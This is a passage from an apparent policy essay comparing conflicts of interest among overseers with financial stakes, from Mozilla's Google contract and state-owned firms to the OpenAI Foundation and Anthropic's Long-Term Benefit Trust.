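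By August 2026 Mozilla was defending more of the court's remedies against Google than it needed to save Gecko, its browser engine. It told the appeals court that the whole set of remedies had "effectively redressed the competitive effects of Google's conduct", according to MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026). Those remedies let Google keep paying Apple, which has plenty of other income. Mozilla said it was taking no position on the other issues in the appeal, and it may have found it easier to defend a ruling that suited it than to ask for a new exemption.

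In principle, Gecko could also have been funded without payments for default search placement. The court could have considered making Google pay into a fund for independent browser engines, whichever search engine their browsers used, much as the Gujarat experiment paid pollution auditors from a central pool. It isn't clear that a judge in an antitrust case could order this, or that Google would pay enough. But a browser developer with no contract to protect would have had more reason than Mozilla to look for such an arrangement.

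### Times when Mozilla went against Google

In 2014 Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as Firefox's default search engine in the United States. It still thought Google was better, but it wanted to encourage competition. Users complained, searched less, and in some cases left Firefox. When Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, Mozilla ended the deal and went back to Google, and its search traffic and revenue recovered. An internal Mozilla document later concluded that the switch had "harmed Firefox".

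The switch to Yahoo shows that Mozilla could leave Google, but Mozilla gave up little money by acting on its principles, because it had made Yahoo guarantee a minimum payment. Leaving would be harder now. Yahoo recently dropped the idea of buying a browser because it didn't think its own search engine would earn enough, which leaves Microsoft as the obvious alternative to Google.

Mozilla has also built Firefox to block many of the hidden trackers that follow people from site to site, and to stop one website's cookies from tracking them on others. Apple has credited Mozilla with inspiring its own policy on tracking. Google has less reason to favor such protections because it sells advertising as well as making a browser. According to Shopifreaks' *Public Knowledge asks the appeals court to force a Chrome divestiture* (2026), critics point to Google's 2025 decision to abandon its plan to block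 cross-site tracking cookies in Chrome.

This is probably the best evidence that Mozilla is willing to annoy Google. But it puts little of Mozilla's money at risk unless Google retaliates. Mozilla earns its share from search advertisements, which depend less on tracking people across the web than other advertisements do.

Mozilla has publicly criticized Google too. The brief cites Mozilla's research on YouTube, which Google owns, and its attack on the privacy labels in Google's app store. In August 2026, Firefox added Startpage, another search engine, as a built-in option in five European countries (Rijo, 2026, *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*). Neither the criticism nor the extra option threatened Google's payments to Mozilla.

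Mozilla has been fairly independent on subjects that don't affect its contract with Google, and it has defended that contract hard. One would expect this if the money had influenced Mozilla, but also if the payments were the only way to keep developing Gecko, its browser engine.

### Losing a contract and losing value

The OpenAI Foundation's dependence on OpenAI is larger than Mozilla's on Google, but it works differently.

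| | Mozilla | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Contract worth about $485 million in 2024 (estimate) | Stock worth $260–290 billion (estimate), plus a warrant |
| Can the company take it away? | Yes, by not renewing | No, though it can dilute the percentage |
| What makes it more valuable | More searches and clicks on advertisements in Firefox | Anything that raises OpenAI's share price |

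If Google didn't renew its contract with Mozilla, Mozilla would lose most of its income at once and would soon have to cut jobs. The OpenAI Foundation could still pay the grants it has promised for the year even if OpenAI's shares lost half their value. Mozilla's directors therefore have more to fear from a single bad decision, even though the sums are much smaller.

Google can also drop Mozilla because of something Mozilla has done, and Mozilla knows this even if Google never threatens it. Google would lose some searches to Bing, but Mozilla's own experiment suggests that the users who search most would go back to Google without Google having to pay for them. Shares leave an overseer freer than a contract does in this respect, because OpenAI Group can't cancel the OpenAI Foundation's shares when the Safety and Security Committee delays a model.

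Mozilla gains nothing when Google sells more cloud computing or more advertisements on YouTube. It can want a smaller Google, as long as Google keeps paying for searches in Firefox. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, gets more than a fifth of any increase in OpenAI's value, whether the increase comes from a new model, a weaker competitor or a bill that fails to pass.

The influence of shares could be harder to detect than the influence of payments. Anyone who suspected that Google's money had affected Mozilla could look at the search case, where Mozilla openly argued that it needed the payments. The OpenAI Foundation may never face a decision on which its whole fortune so obviously depends. A slight preference for growth could instead affect many smaller decisions without being noticeable in any one of them.

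## Governments that own the firms they regulate

Mozilla depends on Google's money but has no formal power over Google. A government that owns shares in a company can also regulate it, so its position is closer to the OpenAI Foundation's.

Suppose a state owns a coal-fired power company that pays it a dividend of $100 million a year. If the environment ministry makes the company fit filters that cost $30 million a year, the government has $30 million less to spend on schools each year. The government therefore has a reason to be lenient, even though no official would get richer and the money would go to a good cause. It would mostly lack that reason if private investors owned the company.

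The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include most rich democracies, advises governments to keep their role as owners of companies clearly separate from their other roles, especially regulation (*Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, 2015). In practice, one ministry usually holds the shares and a different agency enforces the rules. Norway's trade ministry, for example, manages the state's two-thirds stake in the oil company Equinor, while a separate authority inspects offshore platforms for safety.

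The guideline is largely about fair competition, since a government could write rules that favour its own company over private ones. But the OECD also warns of friction inside a government when a regulator acts against a company the government controls. Penalties may also work less well, because the managers of state-owned companies often don't fear bankruptcy or a takeover.

The OECD revised the guidelines in 2024. They aren't binding, and some countries follow them much more closely than others. Separation is also limited because the owner and the regulator usually answer to the same cabinet or president, which no guideline can change.

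### How American regulators treat public bodies

The best data on whether governments are lenient come from the United States. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, using types of facility where public and private owners do much the same work. The air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants (11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (18% public) from 2000 to 2011. The drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities (89% public) from 2010 to 2013.

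They then estimated how a public facility would differ from a similar private one, adjusting for factors such as the state, the year, the facility's earlier violations and how poor the surrounding county was.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent clean air violations | 20% more likely |
| Violations of drinking water health standards | 14% more |
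| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more |
| Punishment of any kind after a clean air violation | 1% less likely (could be chance) |
| Fine after a clean air violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely (could be chance) |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the clean air rules in a given year, so a 9% higher rate is a difference of only about one percentage point.

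The first four rows describe the facilities' behaviour. The regulators' behaviour is more relevant to the OpenAI Foundation, but the evidence on it is weaker because only the difference in fines is statistically significant.

Smaller fines for public bodies may also be sensible. If a city's water utility breaks the law, residents who have already drunk the water would probably pay the fine through higher bills. A regulator also cannot credibly threaten to close the only water supplier in town. Konisky and Teodoro give both reasons, but they also think regulators may sympathize with managers of public agencies as fellow public servants, which is harder to defend.

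Ownership of these facilities was not randomly assigned. A public hospital may have to take patients that private hospitals turn away, and adjusting for local poverty won't fully account for that. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant, though this may be because they were then comparing very different businesses.

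The study also has a more basic limitation as a guide to the OpenAI Foundation. Federal and state agencies enforce these laws, but most of the public facilities belong to cities and other local governments. The federal Environmental Protection Agency doesn't gain financially when a city saves money on filters, so any leniency probably came from sympathy or politics rather than financial interest. That fits the experiments in which people became biased merely by taking a side.

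Other research also suggests that governments are hard to regulate. Davies and Probst report in *Regulating Government* that public bodies run two-thirds of the major facilities in significant violation of the Clean Water Act. This is partly because cities run most sewage works, but Davies and Probst also say that public bodies are more likely than private ones to break the law.

A government-owned company can sometimes have the law changed instead of obeying it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, wanted to finish its Tellico Dam even though the dam threatened an endangered fish. It lost in court, and then Congress exempted the dam from the law protecting the fish.

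### Two agencies that lost some of their jobs

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting nuclear power and making sure it was safe. The two jobs conflicted even though the commission owned no shares in the companies that built reactors, because its officials would have looked foolish if the technology they had promoted turned out to be dangerous.

From 1961 the commission kept its safety regulators apart from the rest of its staff, but both groups answered to the same five commissioners, and critics weren't satisfied. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's procedures for environmental review broke the law. Soon afterwards, some government researchers publicly doubted that the emergency cooling systems in reactors would work, and critics accused the commission of playing down the problem.

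In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development. Distrust of the old commission was one reason for the split, but after the 1973 oil crisis the government also wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy.

The results were mixed. In 1979, four years after the new regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator. This isn't very surprising, since the regulator had inherited its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission.

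The Minerals Management Service's conflict of interest was more like the OpenAI Foundation's because it involved money. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and inspected their rigs. The royalties gave the government a share of the value of the oil produced but no ownership of the companies. A safety rule that delayed drilling would still delay the government's income. The agency collected about $13 billion in an average year, which made it one of the federal government's largest sources of non-tax revenue.

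In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. In May Ken Salazar, the secretary of the interior, ordered the Minerals Management Service split into three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. A presidential commission later concluded that the agency had a built-in incentive to promote drilling.

But the commission also found that the agency lacked money and expertise, which reorganization alone doesn't provide. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

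It is hard to say how much good either split did, because the government also tightened its safety rules after both Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, and any later improvement could have come from the rules. Both cases suggest that the people who knew these agencies best thought the conflict was serious, and that ending a conflict doesn't by itself produce a competent regulator.

### China's cigarettes

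China has kept ownership and regulation of its tobacco industry together. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration regulates the cigarette trade, and the China National Tobacco Corporation makes nearly all of the country's cigarettes, but the two are in practice one organization. In 2023 the industry paid the state about 1.5 trillion yuan (more than $200 billion) in taxes and profits, equivalent to roughly 7% of the government's ordinary revenue.

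China ratified the World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control in 2005. Almost twenty years later, its cigarette packets carried written warnings but no pictures of diseased lungs, and it had no national law against smoking in indoor public places. One explanation is that the state didn't want to lose the money it made from tobacco.

Government ownership can't be the only reason some countries require only written warnings on cigarette packets. American packets have long carried only written warnings, and the American government doesn't make cigarettes. Private tobacco companies can lobby and sue against stricter rules.

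Thailand's government also owns a large cigarette maker, but the finance ministry is responsible for the company, while the health ministry leads on tobacco control. In 2019 Thailand became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging. So a state can own a cigarette company and still regulate it strictly, at least when a different ministry is in charge of the rules. Thailand probably also found this easier because it relies less on tobacco revenue.

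### The American government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* calls this a marked shift, because for decades Washington had supported companies with grants and tax breaks and generally avoided owning them. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*, the shares cost $8.9 billion, $5.7 billion of which came from grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid.

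The administration has since acquired stakes in many more companies. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, counts 41 in all, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

The separation between owner and regulator that the OECD recommends hardly exists in Intel's case. The Commerce Department made the Intel deal and also decides which advanced chips American companies may sell abroad. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, but this restricts it only as a shareholder, and it can still write export rules that help Intel.

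The government also seems to have used its other powers to get the shares. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers that emerged from a lawsuit by Intel shareholders. According to these papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also record advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that Intel should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. The danger here was that a regulator would use threats to become an owner, rather than the more common worry that an owner will regulate too gently.

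There is no public evidence that the stake has changed a regulatory decision about Intel, but President Trump clearly follows its value. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told TIME it had made the government about "$60 billion". Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that this was close to its peak of $61 billion, and that it fell to about $41 billion. An official who boasts about a share price has a reason to dislike decisions that would lower it, even though the money isn't his.

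A government can favour a company without owning any of it. In November 2026 Trump helped Jensen Huang return as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. Nvidia's board had raised concerns that Huang's affair with an alleged Chinese spy might have compromised national security. The day after Trump's intervention, the attorney general rejected calls to investigate Huang, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s Nvidia intervention raises questions about corporate impunity* (2026). The government had no stake in Nvidia at the time, but it took a cut of some of its chip sales. Trump has since mused about buying a stake, and officials told the news site Semafor to take this seriously.

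### OpenAI's offer and Sanders's fund

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed that it and other AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. A public fund would hold the shares. OpenAI's stake was worth about $42.6 billion at the time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). At the company's November valuation it would be worth $62.5 billion. OpenAI presented the proposal as a way to give ordinary people a share of the gains from AI.

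At the time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in those decisions. The Cato Institute (2026) had warned in June that a regulator might hesitate to enforce rules that could lower the valuation of a company the government had backed.

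A government's 5% stake would matter less than the Foundation's stake. In the earlier example of a release worth $50 billion to OpenAI, a government that counted its own gains would tolerate $2.5 billion of extra expected harm, compared with $11 billion for the Foundation.

One could also argue that the stake would change little, because the government already has a bigger financial interest in AI companies through tax. It takes 21% of a company's taxable profits, so it gains when a profitable company grows, yet governments still manage to regulate the companies they tax.

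This is a good reply, but tax, unlike a stake in one company, gives a government little reason to care which company wins. If OpenAI's customers move to Anthropic, Anthropic's taxes will replace much of the lost revenue. Taking 5% of every AI company would have the same advantage, so OpenAI was right to want others to join. But it would still give the government one more reason to side with the industry against the people the industry might harm. A stake also has a price that the president can quote in interviews, while nobody knows how much future tax revenue a delayed release would cost.

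Axios described the talks on the proposal as very preliminary and said that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part. Stan reported that Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. In the interview that TIME published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalizing the AI companies but said "I might" when asked about taking shares in them.

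Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a much larger share of AI companies, partly so that it can control them. A bill he introduced in June 2026 would impose a one-time tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, 2026), payable in shares equal to half of each company. The shares would go into a fund worth about $7 trillion (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and vote its shares to block decisions that hurt the public.

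The commission would have the same combination of power and financial interest as the OpenAI Foundation, but its percentage stake would be more than twice as large. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the conservative policy group American Action Forum, warns that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. This seems right but incomplete. Critics should compare the commission with the present owners, who also gain from growth and have no duty to block harmful decisions for the public's sake.

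The fund's payments to households may be a bigger problem. Sanders's office estimates that a 5% dividend would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. If a strict safety law cut the companies' value by a fifth, each person's payment would fall by about $200, or $800 for a family of four. Voters might still want the law, but they would have a small version of the Foundation's conflict of interest.

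Sanders cites Norway's oil fund as a precedent, but that fund spreads its money over thousands of companies outside Norway, where Norwegian officials don't make the rules. Sanders's fund would hold a half stake in the companies that its owners most want to regulate.

Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in the November elections, but the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless it passes first. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. The new Congress may first take up the stakes the government already holds. CBS News reported that some Democrats worry that nothing stops those stakes from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions.

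### What a foundation can't do

Governments have other income. The American government collects more than $5 trillion a year, so its Intel shares, at $41 billion, are worth less than 1% of its annual revenue. If the shares became worthless, the government wouldn't have to cancel anything. The OpenAI Foundation has almost no assets except its interests in OpenAI. It should therefore have a stronger financial reason to be lenient than the American government has, and perhaps a stronger one than China has to go easy on tobacco.

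Voters can also punish a government that fails to protect them, and fear of losing votes may be one reason Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service within a month of the explosion. The public has no such power over the OpenAI Foundation's directors, because it doesn't elect them. Elections are an imperfect protection, though, because an AI model released in America can harm people abroad who can't vote in American elections.

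A government can also pass laws to make AI companies pay for the damage they do, or to abolish an agency that has too many responsibilities, as Congress did in 1974. The Foundation can't change the law, and splitting its own grant-making from its oversight would depend on its directors or the attorneys general. But the Foundation also can't exempt OpenAI from a law, as Congress exempted the Tellico Dam.

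When a government owns a company, the officials who manage the shares are usually not the ones who inspect the company. At the OpenAI Foundation, the same board is responsible for both the shares and the safety veto.

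## An overseer with no financial stake: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to separate oversight from financial interest. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors through a share that pays nothing, and the trustees are meant to gain nothing when Anthropic's share price rises. But the trustees can't stop a model release themselves, and people with large financial stakes in Anthropic may be able to overrule them.

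The trust has also had to deal with public investors since November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published in The Standard shortly before the listing, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator before the listing, describes five classes of share.

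| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | Almost none |
| F | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than those founders | None | Certain limited matters only |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most of the board |

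The general vote covers ordinary shareholder business and the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. The founders decide how to cast their Class F vote by majority, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore outvote every other shareholder.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4%. Both hold Class N shares, so they have no say in who sits on the board. However, Anthropic can ask Google for another $10 billion of financing if certain conditions are met. A supplier such as Google could use the terms of a contract like this to influence Anthropic without any votes, although Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights doesn't show that any supplier has done so.

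### What the trustees can do

In a trust, trustees hold property for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, and it shares the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It holds a single Class T share, which the trustees can't sell. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes Class T stock as carrying a very small financial claim, but the stock now carries none.

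Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve for a year at a time and can renew one another's terms indefinitely. One of the five places was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

The trust has no equivalent of the safety veto at OpenAI. Suppose the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic's managers disagreed. The trustees could:

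1. advise the managers to wait
2. urge the directors they had elected to vote against the release
3. remove directors who refused, and elect others

The same is true if they lose confidence in Dario Amodei, the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss him and can only elect directors who might.

This is a slow way to stop anything, so it is better suited to correcting a company that has been careless for years than to blocking a release planned for next week. Anthropic was fairly open about this in 2023, when it said it did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions. It wanted the trust to make sure that the company's leaders had reasons to check models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first.

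The trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill one of the trust's four board seats or remove the person in it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders are likely to control the committee, and Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee, but it exempts companies in which one shareholder controls the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board, and this exemption allows a founder to help vet the trust's choice of director.

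The trustees can therefore replace three directors on their own, one short of a majority. If those three oppose releasing a model and the three directors elected by the general vote support it, the remaining director, whom both the trust and the committee had to accept, casts the deciding vote.

Leaving that seat empty could be worse for the trust than a compromise. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous guide to the company before its listing, says that the chief executive broke ties on the board. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. For more than four months, the trust had three of the six directors, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the casting vote. If the tie-break rule survived the listing, the nominating committee could give him that vote again by rejecting every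 candidate for the fourth seat.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic also included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which would let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust came to elect more of the board.

An outside check on the trustees makes sense because they choose their own successors. Without one, they could become incompetent or start using the company for a political cause, and nobody else could do anything about it. Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and said that it is rare to get such a thing right on the first try.

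The trust might need to defy Anthropic's stockholders, but *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Part of the answer was in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which required the approval of at least 75% of the board and a large vote of stockholders to amend the trust's powers. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) gives two routes to that stockholder vote once the trust's powers had been fully in force for a year, one requiring at least 75% of the founders' voting stock and the other 85% of the voting power.

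An amendment required the approval of 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that rounds up to six directors, so any two of the trust's directors could have blocked an amendment.

But those were the rules of a private company, and Anthropic has since rewritten its charter. In the September 2026 version, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares are probably connected to this, since they carry votes on limited matters and no financial rights.

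If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the trustees have more to lose from a cautious decision than almost anyone. In September, each of the seven founders had between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A release that added $50 billion to a company worth $1.5 trillion would make each founder about $670 million richer. Even after giving away 80% of their wealth, as they have promised, each would keep more than $130 million of the gain.

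Giving employees a vote offers some protection, because the founders can't act alone and employees who worry about safety could side with the trustees. Even without a formal vote, a company's staff can probably defeat its overseer by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

The trust will probably become more powerful as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. After most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which make it harder for outside investors to take over the board quickly.

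### How disinterested the trustees are

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four trustees as of October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank
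- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard

Anthropic calls its trustees financially disinterested, and its arrangements are meant to insulate them from the company's financial performance. That should remove the simplest conflict of interest. In the earlier algebra, a trustee's s is zero, so a rise in Anthropic's value gives the trustee no financial reason to tolerate extra harm.

A fixed fee for serving as a trustee would do little harm to the trustee's independence, because it wouldn't rise when Anthropic released a model. Anthropic's managers also couldn't punish a strict trustee by refusing to renew the appointment, because the other trustees make that decision. A very large fee might still make a trustee reluctant to upset the other trustees.

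The prospect of a job at Anthropic is more worrying, because a trustee who hopes to work there has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and a senior job may well come with shares. In January 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as a trustee. In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. This doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee. A rule that trustees must wait a few years before joining the company would solve most of the problem.

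Trustees' employers may also hope for donations from Anthropic's shareholders. The founders' shares were worth about $141 billion at the offer price, so their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth could put about $113 billion into good causes. Many employees have pledged shares too. Many nonprofits will hope for some of this money, and a global health charity, a think tank and a university are all plausible recipients. A trustee who runs a nonprofit might hesitate to anger people who could fund its next ten years of work. The trustee would gain nothing personally, but neither would the university officials whose institutional conflicts the Institute of Medicine took seriously.

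Anthropic calls the trustees "disinterested" but doesn't use the word for the directors they elect. Its 2023 account of the trust noted that companies often pay directors in shares, which aligns their incentives with stockholders' financial interests. If the trust's directors hold shares, they have a personal stake in the releases they vote on, and the trustees, who have no such stake, can't vote. A modest grant of shares might not matter to Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix and one of the trust's directors, because he is a billionaire, but the trust can't count on every director being that wealthy.

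### The trust's influence so far

The trustees have put directors they picked in charge of safety on Anthropic's board. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust appointed Narasimhan, according to Anthropic, and loops infers that it appointed Liddell too. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He therefore knows what it is like to hold back a product until someone else is satisfied that it is safe, but he has also spent his career trying to get products approved.

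The trustees' advice is harder to assess. Anthropic calls the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and the trustees advise its leaders on major decisions. Outsiders are unlikely to hear about it when managers drop a risky plan because a trustee objected in private, or when managers ignore the trustees' advice.

Critics mostly doubt that the trust would win a serious fight with Anthropic. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Head Topics that the trust can hold the company to account on safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit is costly.

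Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Only Shah remains of those five, and none of the four current trustees became known for work on AI safety. Fontaine's knowledge of national security and Bernanke's of financial crises are relevant to some of the dangers. But the trustees would need expert advice to judge whether a particular model is safe, and many of the people who know most about Anthropic's models work for Anthropic.

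### Whether an overseer should own shares

One argument for giving overseers a stake is that company law relies heavily on owners to watch managers, because owners lose money when managers are lazy or dishonest. Trustees with other work and no money at stake may not read a long safety report closely. The empty board seat fits this worry, although the trustees may have been choosing carefully.

Shares give an overseer a reason to look for some dangers but not others. Suppose a trustee owned $1 million of Anthropic stock, and a new model had a flaw that would drive away customers and cut the share price by 10%. The trustee would lose $100,000 if nobody found the flaw, which is a good reason to ask questions. Now suppose the flaw would instead help criminals attack strangers' computers and would cost Anthropic nothing. The trustee would gain nothing by finding it, and would lose money if finding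 it delayed a profitable release.

Anthropic's shareholders already worry about lost customers, and two of them, Amazon and Google, can afford very good analysts. An overseer is supposed to look for the harms that those shareholders have little reason to care about, and a financial stake does not help with that and may hurt.

Time and expertise would do more than shares to solve the problem of uninformed trustees. Anthropic could pay trustees a fixed salary for two days' work a week and give them a few full-time researchers whom managers couldn't dismiss. That would cost very little for a company that raised more than $100 billion in November. A salary wouldn't guarantee effort, but neither would shares.

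A large endowment would also let an overseer pay for its own lawyers and experts. The OpenAI Foundation could easily do this if it chose. The trust can't sell its one share, so it would need another source of money for a fight with the founders, and the obvious one is the company they run. This weakness is a reason to give the trust its own money, which could just as well be in government bonds as in Anthropic shares.

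Anthropic's listing is strong evidence that investors will fund a company whose overseers don't share their losses. Anthropic had warned investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The company and some existing shareholders still sold about $107 billion of shares in the public offering and a private sale alongside it, and the total reached nearly $120 billion after the banks took up their option on extra shares. The price closed at $88.91 on 20 November, 7% above the offer price.

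Investors may have bought shares because they think the trust makes Anthropic safer and so more valuable, or because they expect the trustees never to interfere.

On balance, the trustees' lack of a financial stake seems right, at least for harms to outsiders. It removes only bias that comes from money, though, and the auditing experiments suggest that affiliation with a company can also distort judgement. The trust probably does better than the OpenAI Foundation on affiliation too, because none of its four trustees is a director of Anthropic, while most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

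But an overseer with excellent motives can still lose. Anthropic's trustees have almost no financial reason to hold back, but they need the help of a jointly chosen director, and even then the founders and employees could overrule them. The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger power, a direct veto, and a huge financial reason not to use it.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a charitable fund within the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $75 billion. The Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic says none of the shares will pay for lobbying or political donations.

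The Fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a tax-exempt charity. Anthropic says it chose this form so that the Fund could give in different ways. Because Anthropic owns the Fund, Anthropic's board ultimately controls it unless the Fund's terms give the decisions to someone else. As of October, Anthropic had not yet disclosed in detail how the Fund would be governed or when it would pay out money, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

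The Fund is separate from the trust, as Kahn notes. The trustees' influence over it is therefore probably indirect, through the directors they elect.

Anthropic's board may choose to give the Fund another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. As of October, Anthropic had published neither the baseline nor the way it would count the rises. The Fund's share depends heavily on whether each step is 50% above the value at the previous step or adds 50% of the original baseline. The table shows that share under each reading, assuming the board always adds the full 2%, the Fund keeps all its shares and nothing dilutes them.

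| Anthropic's value compared with the baseline | Each step is 50% more than the last | Each step is half the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5% | 5% |
| Twice | 7% | 9% |
| Three times | 9% | 13% |
| Five times | 11% | 21% |
| Ten times | 15% | 41% |

Anthropic's other shareholders seem very unlikely to accept 41%, so the smaller figures are probably closer to what is intended.

Like OpenAI's warrant, this arrangement gives charity a larger share of the company if the company does very well. If Anthropic's value rises by 49% from a baseline of, say, $1.5 trillion, the Fund's 5% is worth about $112 billion. If it rises by 50% and the board adds the 2%, the Fund's stake is worth about $158 billion. A director who cared about the Fund would have a strong reason to want that last percentage point of growth. But the board can give the Fund more shares whenever it likes, so the threshold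 shouldn't tempt directors as much as a binding promise would. The extra shares would dilute the other shareholders' stakes.

### Charitable money inside the company or in the overseer

Keeping the money inside Anthropic has the clear advantage of leaving the trustees' own motives unchanged. A 5% charitable stake also adds fairly little to the directors' reasons to favour growth, because they already have to consider shareholders' returns. At OpenAI, by contrast, the charitable stake belongs to the body whose committee can stop a release.

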